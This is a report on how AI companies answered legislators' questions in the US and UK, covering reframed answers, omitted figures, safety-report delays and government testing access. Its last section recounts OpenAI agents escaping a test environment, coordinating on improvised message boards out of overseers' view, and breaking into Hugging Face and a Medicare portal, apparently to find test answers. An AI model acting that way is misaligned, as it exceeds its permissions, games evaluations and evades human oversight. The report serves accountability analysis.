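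Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, tried to identify unwillingness more directly. He asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against and why, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). His office added that the question implied lawmakers should pursue that guardrail. A company that expects this has a reason to name a rule it could easily accept. It may also oppose a rule because the rule would be expensive and do little for safety. The companies' reasons are therefore more useful than their choice of guardrail, because legislators can check those reasons with engineers or rival companies.

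A committee will learn more about catastrophic risk if it asks several specific questions instead of asking for the chance of human extinction. It can ask how often a named safeguard failed in a named test, how long the developer took to notice its last serious incident, and what result would make the developer stop training a model. A developer can answer all three without knowing the chance of extinction. If the developer has never decided what result would make it stop, the committee should know that too.

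## Answers to US senators that changed the question

Changing a question can be harder to notice than refusing to answer it, because the executive still answers a related question, often truthfully. Sam Altman of OpenAI did this at a hearing on 16 May 2023, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal said that his own biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs, and asked for Altman's. Altman responded to the point about jobs instead, saying that AI would eliminate some but that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future.

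Gary Marcus, an AI researcher on the same panel, objected that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. Altman might not have given this second answer if Marcus had not objected, though Blumenthal had invited the first one by bringing up jobs himself.

### The letter from five senators

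Written replies are easier to check, because staff can compare each one with its question. Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators (2024) sent Altman a letter on 22 July 2024 with twelve numbered questions, several with more than one part. They asked for answers by 13 August, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July.

The table compares some of the questions with Kwon's answers, as reported by NDTV and quoted in a follow-up letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024).

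| No. | Asked | Answered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honor its promise of 20% of its computing resources for safety research? If so, how? If not, what is the percentage? | Yes, for safety work across the company over several years | How much it had used so far |
| 2 | Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual | Nothing |
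| 3 | Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales? | It had never canceled vested equity | Share sales |
| 4 and 6 | How can staff raise concerns, and does OpenAI forbid retaliation? Have staff raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Through an anonymous hotline, among other ways, and the handbook forbids retaliation | Whether staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity |
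| 9 | Will it commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model before release? | It was "moving towards an agreement" on early access with the US AI Safety Institute | A firm commitment |

Kwon's answer on non-disparagement shows that OpenAI could answer a question directly and state the exception. The missing answer on cybersecurity is less damning than it looks, because some employees at any large technology company will have complained about security. It would be more worrying if nobody at OpenAI ever had. The senators would have learned more by asking what the complaints were and what the company did about them.

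Kwon's hedged answer about government testing turned out to be accurate. OpenAI signed an agreement with the institute before mid-September, so a legislator who treated the hedge as a refusal would have been wrong. In July the company may have been unwilling to promise something it was still negotiating.

The senators also made it easy to leave things out by combining several questions into one. Question 10 alone asked how OpenAI monitors its models after release, what misuse it had seen, how large a risk must become before monitoring is likely to catch it, and what the company had learned. The part about the size of the risk was the hardest to answer with generalities and would have worked better as a separate question.

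### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company called this problem "superalignment" and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. Researchers need a lot of compute, or computing power, for this work because they run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with colleagues who are building products.

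The senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety. That is much more than OpenAI had promised, which was 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the next four years. The original promise would require 20 units, or 2% of the total, while the one in the senators' question would require 200.

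Kwon did not correct the senators. He wrote that at least 20% of the computing power "we had secured" would go to AI safety over several years, and that OpenAI was still honoring this commitment. A careful reader can tell from the past tense that the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. NDTV's reporter, like the senators, described the commitment as 20% of "its computing resources".

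Kwon also broadened the commitment's purpose, writing that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not only to one team. In a post on X the next day, Altman also promised the computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company".

Kwon was partly right. The 2023 announcement called the new team OpenAI's main bet in basic research, but also said "we expect many teams to contribute". So the promise was to a research problem, and other teams' work on it could count. However, the announcement was about controlling superhuman AI, not safety in general. Stopping ChatGPT from giving advice on self-harm is safety work, so it would count under Kwon's description but not under the original one.

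By the time Kwon wrote, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved their team. The senators cited a May 2024 Fortune report that the company had never fulfilled the commitment. According to Fortune's sources, the team's share never came close to 20%, and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Even if the sources were right, OpenAI did not necessarily break the promise as written, because the team existed for only about ten months of the four years and the company could give the work more computing power later. But refusing requests from the team that was supposed to lead the work is hard to reconcile with the promise's purpose.

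A legislator would need different records to check each version. To check the team's share, they would need its requests for chips, the managers' decisions and the amount of computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Former members of the team could confirm or dispute much of this. To check the company-wide version, an auditor would need to know how much computing power every project used and which projects OpenAI counted as safety work. OpenAI could keep that promise without buying or reassigning any chips if it counted enough of its existing work as safety. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it intends to catch up.

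In the follow-up parts of their question, the senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the promise, so by saying yes, Kwon avoided having to give a number. They would have done better to ask how many chip-hours the 20% came to, how many OpenAI had used by 30 June 2024, and on which projects.

### The follow-up by Warren and Trahan

On 8 August 2024 Warren and Trahan sent Altman questions based partly on Kwon's reply, which said that OpenAI had opened its anonymous hotline in March 2024. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them and whether the company had punished any of the employees involved. These questions would be hard to reframe unnoticed, because the first two require numbers and the others require specific facts about the reports.

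Kwon had also written that the employee handbook allows staff to report concerns to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which document takes precedence if the handbook and an employment agreement conflict. The answer matters because employees may not be able to rely on a right in the handbook if they have signed a contract that takes it away.

Kwon said a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models "above a certain capability threshold". The lawmakers asked what the threshold was and how the board decides. They also asked for a list of every product that had bypassed OpenAI's safety procedures, and a chart showing who can veto a release and who can overrule a veto.

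The senators asked whether the planned agreement would let the US AI Safety Institute delay or stop the release of a model. Kwon's phrase "early access" does not answer that question. In written answers the following year, Altman called the arrangement a "voluntary partnership", which suggests that the institute could test models but not block them.

Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August, but like the five senators, they wrote as individual members, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. Their letter still shows how to respond to an answer that changes the question. They asked for the figures and documents that OpenAI should have if Kwon's reassurances were true.

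### Altman's support for licensing in 2023

Altman twice gave senators a clear answer to a question other than the one they had asked. In 2023 he said that the government should license powerful models, and in 2025 he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

At the May 2023 hearing, Sam Altman testified under oath that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements" for companies that build or release models above a certain capability level. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a license, and asked, "Do you agree, Mr. Altman, that these tools you're creating should be licensed?" Altman said, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that the agency should be able to take a license away.

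Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", safety standards with specific tests a model must pass before release, and independent audits. His example of a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He offered to give Kennedy's office a long list of other things to test for, and agreed to send it when Kennedy asked.

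Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for a "specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman's reply of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), described OpenAI's process. He wrote that OpenAI tests wholly new models extensively and small changes less, and that a safety board reviews models likely to have much greater capabilities. He said OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, and at other times judged overall that its understanding of the risks had "converged" and its safeguards were sufficient.

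Altman gave no list and no pass marks, but his answer implies that OpenAI had no fixed set of tests that every model must pass, since it relied partly on judgment. Kennedy would have learned this sooner if Altman had begun with "no". The written question was also ambiguous. It could have meant the tests that Altman had proposed at the hearing for a law to require, or just as easily the tests that OpenAI already used.

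Kennedy also asked for a list of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Altman enclosed GPT-4's system card and gave the page numbers for the safety problems, tests and safeguards, so Kennedy's staff could easily check whether the card answered the question.

In the same written answers, Altman again supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements", but said they should apply to future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He added that nobody had settled how to define such models or how to avoid burdening small companies.

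### Altman's opposition to prior approval in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz, the chair, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

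Cruz's wording made any other answer difficult, because he assumed the process would be heavy-handed and asked only how much harm it would do. His comparison was also inaccurate. The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Schatz, who spoke next, said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval.

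Most of Altman's reasons had little to do with approving models. He warned against limits on training data and against failing to build data centers and manufacture chips in the United States. The relevant reason was his worry that the government might set standards before the industry had worked out what they should be. Cruz did not ask whether Altman still supported the agency he had proposed in 2023, and Altman did not mention it in his reply.

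Schatz asked Altman whether "self-regulation is sufficient at the current moment". Altman said no and added that some policy was good, but said that as he learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his view, and he gave no example of what he had learned. Asked later about limiting state AI laws, he said that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great to him.

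Altman's change of mind is defensible. In 2023 he had named two unsolved problems with licensing, and he may have concluded from later proposals that legislators would solve them badly. Competition with China had also become a larger concern. He told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and a delay for government approval matters more when a rival is close behind. By 2025 the government could already test OpenAI's models through the AI Safety Institute, which gave it some of the information a license application would have provided.

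In his written answers, Altman still asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, to develop better ways to measure what models can do. This request fits his worry about setting rules too early.

However, Altman's own prepared statement weakens the case. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during President Trump's term, and that the same capabilities would create new risks. In 2023 he had wanted licenses for models above a threshold of capability. By that reasoning, the need for licenses had grown. A voluntary testing agreement also lacks the main feature of his earlier proposal, an agency that could take away a company's license.

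Self-interest could explain either position. In 2023 OpenAI was ahead of its rivals, and a license requirement might have kept smaller companies from catching up. In 2025 it wanted to build quickly, and the committee's chair opposed regulation. But Altman may also have honestly changed his mind, so the change alone is poor evidence of bad faith. A senator could learn more by reading Altman's 2023 proposal to him and asking which part he no longer supports and what evidence persuaded him.

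OpenAI had changed its position again by September 2026, when Business Standard reported that it was urging Congress to require testing standards and independent assessments. This is closer to Altman's 2023 position, but a law could require tests and still let a company release a model that failed them. Legislators would need to ask OpenAI whether it wants the government to be able to stop a release. They may have to ask more than once, since Representative Greg Casar complained that month that OpenAI had been "silent" in its reply to him on whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had adequate guardrails.

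### How to read the written answers of 2025

Several senators sent Altman written questions after the 2025 hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee printed his answers below the questions, which makes it easy to see where he changed the question.

| Senator | Asked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz | Will OpenAI commit to regular public disclosures? | It has "a long track record of transparency" |
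| Schatz | Does it maintain its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration? | It "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI |
| Schatz | Does it maintain the Frontier AI Safety Commitments? | It "remains committed to fulfilling" them |
| Markey | Does it use backup diesel generators? | Not currently |
| Markey | How much energy did it take to train GPT-4.1? | It is working to reduce energy use |

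Altman directly answered only one of the two almost identical questions about commitments. He wrote that OpenAI remained committed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and linked to a progress report. He answered the question about the promises to the Biden administration by naming a general aim that OpenAI could pursue whether or not it kept those promises.

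OpenAI avoided putting a plain "yes" in the record, so Schatz could not use its answer to hold the company to those promises. The answer does not show that OpenAI had dropped them. Cruz had opened the hearing by attacking Biden's AI policy, and OpenAI wanted the Trump administration's help to build data centers, so the company may have kept every promise and preferred not to publicize that it still followed a Biden program.

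Altman's omission on energy is stronger evidence that OpenAI was withholding something. His answer about generators shows that the company was willing to give some facts about its operations, and Senator Edward Markey had asked only for an estimate of the energy. Meta, a rival, had already published similar information. Its model card for Llama 3.1 gives the chip-hours used in training and the chips' maximum power, which put the chips' energy use at up to about 27.5 gigawatt-hours. OpenAI could probably have made a similar estimate, but it gave neither a number nor a reason for leaving one out. But the omission doesn't show that the number was high, since OpenAI may have worried that rivals could use it to work out how much computing power the model took.

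Some answers are true only because the speaker has changed the time period. At the hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar cited a report that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, were getting worse. She asked what standards or metrics OpenAI used to check whether its models' outputs were correct. Altman named none and said that hallucinations were "getting much better", comparing current models with the first version of ChatGPT.

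OpenAI did have a metric. Three weeks earlier, its system card for a model called o3 had reported that, on a test of factual questions about people, o3 made false claims in 33% of cases, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall. Altman may have been right about the trend since 2022, but Klobuchar was asking about a recent change, and the company's figures supported her concern. Her staff could have found these figures in the system card and asked Altman to explain them.

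Schatz also asked Altman whether ensuring thorough tests before release was one of the board's core responsibilities. Altman did not say yes or no. He wrote that the board had formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, that company leaders brief it on safety tests, and that it "exercises oversight over major model releases". His answer implies that the board accepts some responsibility, but it does not show how well the committee does its job.

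Sixteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Blumenthal (2026) asked the company when it had told the committee about the breaches. He also asked which, if any, of the committee's recommendations OpenAI had rejected or not carried out. Describing the committee's duties again would not answer either question, because the first requires a date and the second a list.

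## Absence from hearings and silence about safety tests in the UK

On 4 February 2025 two House of Commons committees held a joint hearing on AI and copyright without the best-known AI developers. The government was then consulting on a plan to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the session, said she had invited Google and OpenAI. According to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025), the companies replied that they were "unable to take part in this public session" while the consultation was open, and the committees "chose not to press them".

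The companies may not have settled their positions by the time of the hearing. OpenAI submitted its response to the consultation three weeks later, on 25 February. But the open consultation did not keep other interested parties away. Vinous Ali spoke for the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 startups. Onwurah said the group was probably still preparing its response, but Ali told MPs plainly that it wanted a broad copyright exception with no opt-out.

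Because the largest developers were absent, others had to explain how those companies work. James Smith, whose startup Human Native AI was less than a year old, told MPs that companies like Google and OpenAI need huge amounts of data and that their models had already been trained on most of the internet. The two committees then sent ministers joint recommendations, including that no option should go ahead without a working technical solution, but they had not been able to ask Google or OpenAI whether one existed.

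### Onwurah's questions and the replies

Onwurah wrote to both companies on 12 March, after the consultation closed. *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright* (Mann, 2025) quotes her as saying it was "critical to understand if they believe they can meet the Government's ambitions".

Her letter contained four questions, according to Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI*. She asked, among other things, whether the companies had proposed technology for an "entirely transparent" rights environment, whether they had suggested simple ways for creators to exercise their rights, and whether they would publish their submissions. She wanted to see the submissions even if the companies didn't publish them, and asked both companies to attend any future public session.

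OpenAI and Google both replied on 2 April, the day of her deadline, and supplied their full submissions. OpenAI announced this in *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) and published its submission the same day. Google (2025) said it would publish its own later and was available for future hearings. The companies therefore kept quiet only as long as their stated reason lasted, which counts in their favor. But the committee had lost the chance to question them before it advised ministers.

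Google answered the question about simple tools with details that anyone can check, describing Google-Extended, a setting in a website's robots.txt file that keeps the site's content out of training for Google's Gemini models but leaves the site in Google Search. But Onwurah had asked about creators, "individually or collectively", and Google answered about web publishers, who are often not the creators.

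On transparency, Google mostly explained why it opposed disclosure. It said developers could not identify the copyright status of every work because nobody has to register copyright and ownership records are unreliable. This is probably true, but owners could recognize their own works if they saw a list. Google also said the web changes too fast to keep a summary of it up to date. This argument is weaker because the data used to train a finished model no longer changes.

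Google argued that disclosure could help people attack its models and reveal trade secrets in how it selects and prepares data. The first worry is reasonable, because an attacker who knew which websites a developer relied on could plant misleading text there. But a regulator could see the data in confidence. Google preferred the existing system, in which courts can order disclosure during a lawsuit. An author would then have to sue before finding out whether Google had used their work.

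OpenAI was franker about money in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). It objected that the government's plan would force developers to reveal their "most sensitive training details" and so strengthen copyright owners in negotiations. It said owners wanted similar rules in the EU mainly "to increase licensing leverage and initiate litigation". Such secrecy mainly protects developers that used owners' works without permission, although innocent developers would also save the cost of defending weak lawsuits.

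In their submissions, Google and OpenAI also disagreed on the point the committees most wanted to settle. Google wrote that "appropriate technical solutions exist" for opting out. OpenAI wrote that developers struggled to tell which works they could use under the EU's opt-out system because it lacked clear technical standards. At a hearing, MPs could have asked each company to respond to the other.

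### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's silence about its safety tests caused a separate dispute that year. In 2024 Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing them. The commitments set no deadline for these reports and let companies withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society would justify.

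Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major new model. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests, according to TIME. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with test results. Google reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. It said outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

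Google's Tulsee Doshi, who had testified in Australia the year before, explained the delay on 3 April. She said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests and that it would publish a card when the model was ready for full launch. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, which is hard to reconcile with calling the release experimental. Her explanation also means that Google could not claim ignorance, because it already had the results. She did not say that publishing them would help attackers or rivals.

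On 29 August, 60 lawmakers accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI, organized their open letter to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Three more people have since signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Of the 63 signatories, only 14 are MPs, while 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 belong to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Google had no legal duty to answer the letter, and no committee had ordered it to.

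The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. They also wanted it to say which governments and outside groups had tested each release, and exactly when.

The timing mattered because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can help a developer fix dangerous faults before release only if it gets the model before then. Google had earlier declined to tell journalists whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the letter, Google denied any breach and said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo checks by AISI and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

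Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. Most readers would take the first statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before the public got it. That statement may still be accurate, since Google kept developing the model after the preview, but it omitted the most important fact, which is when AISI got the model.

In August, Google also named three of its other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This caused no apparent harm, so it is hard to see why security had required silence in April. Google may have needed permission from the testers or AISI, but it did not give that as a reason.

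The late card did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline and called for outside testing before release only "as appropriate". The lawmakers' complaint about Google's five-month silence on government testing was stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments were involved. It finally did so in statements to journalists.

Other developers were no more punctual. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Musk's xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind's headquarters were in London. Because delays were common, a legislator could infer little about Gemini's safety from the missing card, and the safety results were not alarming when they came out.

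### AISI's access and ministers' answers

AISI has no legal right to examine a model. A developer decides whether to share one, how long before release, and whether to include a version without the usual safeguards. AISI tests what it receives and tells the developer about any weaknesses it finds. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model.

Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary that July, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. AISI still had no legal right of access when four companies appeared before a Commons committee in October 2026.

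Because access is voluntary, MPs need to know which companies grant it. In January 2026, an MP assumed that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or can access. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and said AISI aimed to publish results where possible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

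Narayan did not explain these sensitivities, but some are easy to imagine. If AISI named an unreleased model, rivals would learn that it exists and might be coming soon, and spies could learn that a government laboratory has access to it. Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company that expects embarrassment may stop sharing its models.

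These reasons apply mainly to unreleased models, but the MP had asked about released models. Answering "yes" or "no" for each company would not have revealed launch dates or weaknesses.

The government soon gave part of the answer anyway. In March an MP asked whether its memoranda of understanding (cooperation agreements) with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained specific and measurable deliverables. In a reply also published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan pointed to the published agreements and gave examples of joint work, such as an assistant that Anthropic was building for the government's website. Narayan did not say whether the parties had agreed on any measurable deliverables, but did say that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of the weaknesses AISI helped to find "before releasing their models".

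AISI must therefore have had early access to at least some of those two companies' models. In January Narayan had declined to discuss access at all, though he could probably have disclosed then what he disclosed in March. Neither answer revealed anything about xAI or Meta.

The government's policy also protects any company that refuses to cooperate. If AISI listed every released model it had tested beforehand, the omissions would show which developers had refused it access, and those developers would have a reason to grant it. Ministers might worry that such a list would instead make reluctant companies less willing to cooperate, and there is no good evidence about which effect would be larger.

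Without this information, Parliament often cannot tell whether AISI examined a model before the public could use it, how long the testers had, what they could examine, or whether the developer fixed what they found. MPs also can't easily check a company's claim that AISI has tested its model. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, and the public learned this because Google told a journalist. A committee could ask AISI for the access dates of models that have been public for at least three months, and offer to hear anything more sensitive in private. This would avoid most of the problems Narayan seemed to have in mind.

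### Six replies to the Treasury Committee

Companies gave Parliament fuller answers when the questions were less threatening. On 17 September 2025 Meg Hillier, chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (Hillier, 2025), she asked AWS eight questions and each of the others twelve. She gave them two weeks to reply and warned that she would publish their replies. The committee published replies from the companies on 9 October (Treasury Committee, 2025).

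The companies gave their most specific answers to questions about products and plans, judging by the highlights in Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*. AWS listed chatbots, document processing and loan assessments among the main uses of its AI. Google listed customer chatbots and detecting money laundering, and Microsoft named firms that used its products. Hillier also asked whether each company had a strategy for AI in financial services, and Meta said it had none.

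Hillier also asked how each company would be affected if the Treasury designated it a "critical third party", meaning a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. AWS and Google said they expected to be designated, and Google said it was already prepared, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

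The companies' answers about outages were more general, describing layers of protection such as data centers in different places. Later in October, an AWS outage took several companies' services offline, including those of Lloyds Banking Group. The outage does not make the answers false, because Hillier had asked how the companies had prepared, which they could answer without saying how often their systems failed. She would have learned more by asking for the date, length and cause of every serious outage in the past three years.

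Her question about bias had the same weakness. She asked every company except AWS how it made sure its models avoided discrimination, which the companies could answer by describing their procedures. A request for the latest test results would have been harder to answer in general terms. Radmore's highlights contain no answers about bias, checking the models' outputs or AI-driven trading, but the list is short, and the companies may have answered those questions.

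The companies had little reason to withhold answers. Describing how banks use their products is good advertising, and Hillier did not ask for training data or failed safety tests. Still, the replies suggest that Google and OpenAI stayed away from the copyright hearing for some reason other than a general unwillingness to answer Parliament.

The designations also gave British financial regulators legal powers to demand information from the cloud companies. Since 13 July 2026, the regulators have been able to require Google Cloud to explain an outage that affects banks, but AISI still needs Google DeepMind's consent to test a model before release.

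## Answers after AI agents broke into outside systems

Legislators can rarely tell what a company has left out of an answer, because they often know only what it tells them. Two partial exceptions came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face discovered the first break-in before OpenAI did, but the Australian government didn't know about the second until OpenAI reported it. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of whether a company answers more fully when outsiders already know some of the facts.

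### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had lowered their safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, later investigated. Casar wrote that, according to the published reports, roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and none alerted a human.

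*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's report of 26 August, which is the source of many of the dates below. Most of the other dates come from legislators' letters.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | The first entry appears on the agents' message board. |
| 26 May | The agents get onto the internet. |
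| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and the internet without permission. |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, but tests continue. |
| 10–12 July | The agents find and use Hugging Face credentials. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff notice unusual activity and connect it to Hugging Face. |
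| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were responsible. |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the agents also got into accounts on other services. |
| 31 July | The leaders of a House subcommittee ask for a briefing. |
| 10 August | House Democrats send 23 questions. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR publishes the outside investigation. |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to the House Democrats. |
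| 9–10 September | Three senators send letters. |

Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it, according to the subcommittee leaders' letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The Republican and the Democrat who signed the letter asked for a briefing and posed no numbered questions. A briefing may get franker answers, but it leaves the public without a list of what the company failed to answer.

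OpenAI took responsibility one day after it connected its agents to the break-in. That was prompt, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and said it suspected an AI agent, so the company might have identified OpenAI anyway.

The August report disclosed more than outside pressure alone can easily explain. OpenAI volunteered that one of its teams had seen an agent misbehaving in late May, which Hugging Face could not have known, and said that it had not understood the implications at the time. Senator Josh Hawley later called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after noticing a problem. Stanciuc points out that the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI.

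But the report was incomplete. According to Blumenthal, outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and had tried to cut off access. If so, the company left out something it knew, although an employee who blocked a strange website in June may not have understood what the agents were doing there. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

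OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not study the message board's first six weeks or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed access to data from only one week. One of these accounts may result from confusing the length of the access with the period the data covered. METR listed as an open question whether the incident "was part of a broader pattern".

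### A published report as an answer

In the letter of 10 August, Casar (2026) and his colleagues asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer their questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and referred them to its own report, a talk it had given at a security conference, the outside investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and another company, JFrog.

The table compares some of the questions with OpenAI's published account and with what Casar's letter of 2 September listed as still missing.

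| No. | Asked | Answered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When did the agents get online and into Hugging Face, and when did OpenAI find out? | 26 May, 10–12 July and 19–20 July | Nothing that Casar lists |
| 2 | Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 | Nothing that Casar lists |
| 4 | How many times had such models got onto the internet without permission? | There were "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" | The number |
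| 8 | In which earlier tests were monitoring systems disconnected, as Reuters had reported? | No answer | Whether the report was true |
| 11 | How dangerous had OpenAI rated these models under its own safety policy, and were the required safeguards in place? | No answer | The rating, its date and who decided it |
| 12 | What were the task prompt and the scoring incentives? | A description | The text |
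| 13 | How often in the past year had internal models exceeded their permissions, and how many cases had OpenAI disclosed? | No answer | Both numbers |
| 19 | Had OpenAI paused training? | It paused reinforcement learning on frontier models until it had improved security | Nothing that Casar lists |
| 21 | Had it told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident? | It named none | Whether it had told any |

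OpenAI explained fairly well how this attack happened. It said much less about how often its agents had done similar things, which outsiders could not work out for themselves.

OpenAI may have left some of the gaps because it didn't know the answers. It was still searching its old records for other incidents, so it may not have had a final count for questions 4 and 13, although it could have given the count so far. But it must have known how it had rated its own models and whether it had called the police. Secrecy is also a weak reason for withholding the rating, since the company had publicly rated another model as a high cybersecurity risk in February. It had a better reason to withhold the task prompt, because later models could learn a published test during training.

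The report largely answered the first question, and referring legislators to it saved OpenAI from writing everything twice. But OpenAI chose what to put in the report. It had received the 23 questions 16 days before publication, so it could have covered more of them in the report or said why it would not.

Whether the company should have released the logs is harder to judge. Casar complained that access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. But logs of a successful attack might help other attackers, and they could contain Hugging Face's private data. Showing them to a committee's staff in confidence would have let Congress check the company's account.

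### What the senators asked for

Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal communications, exhaustive technical information and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. He also asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

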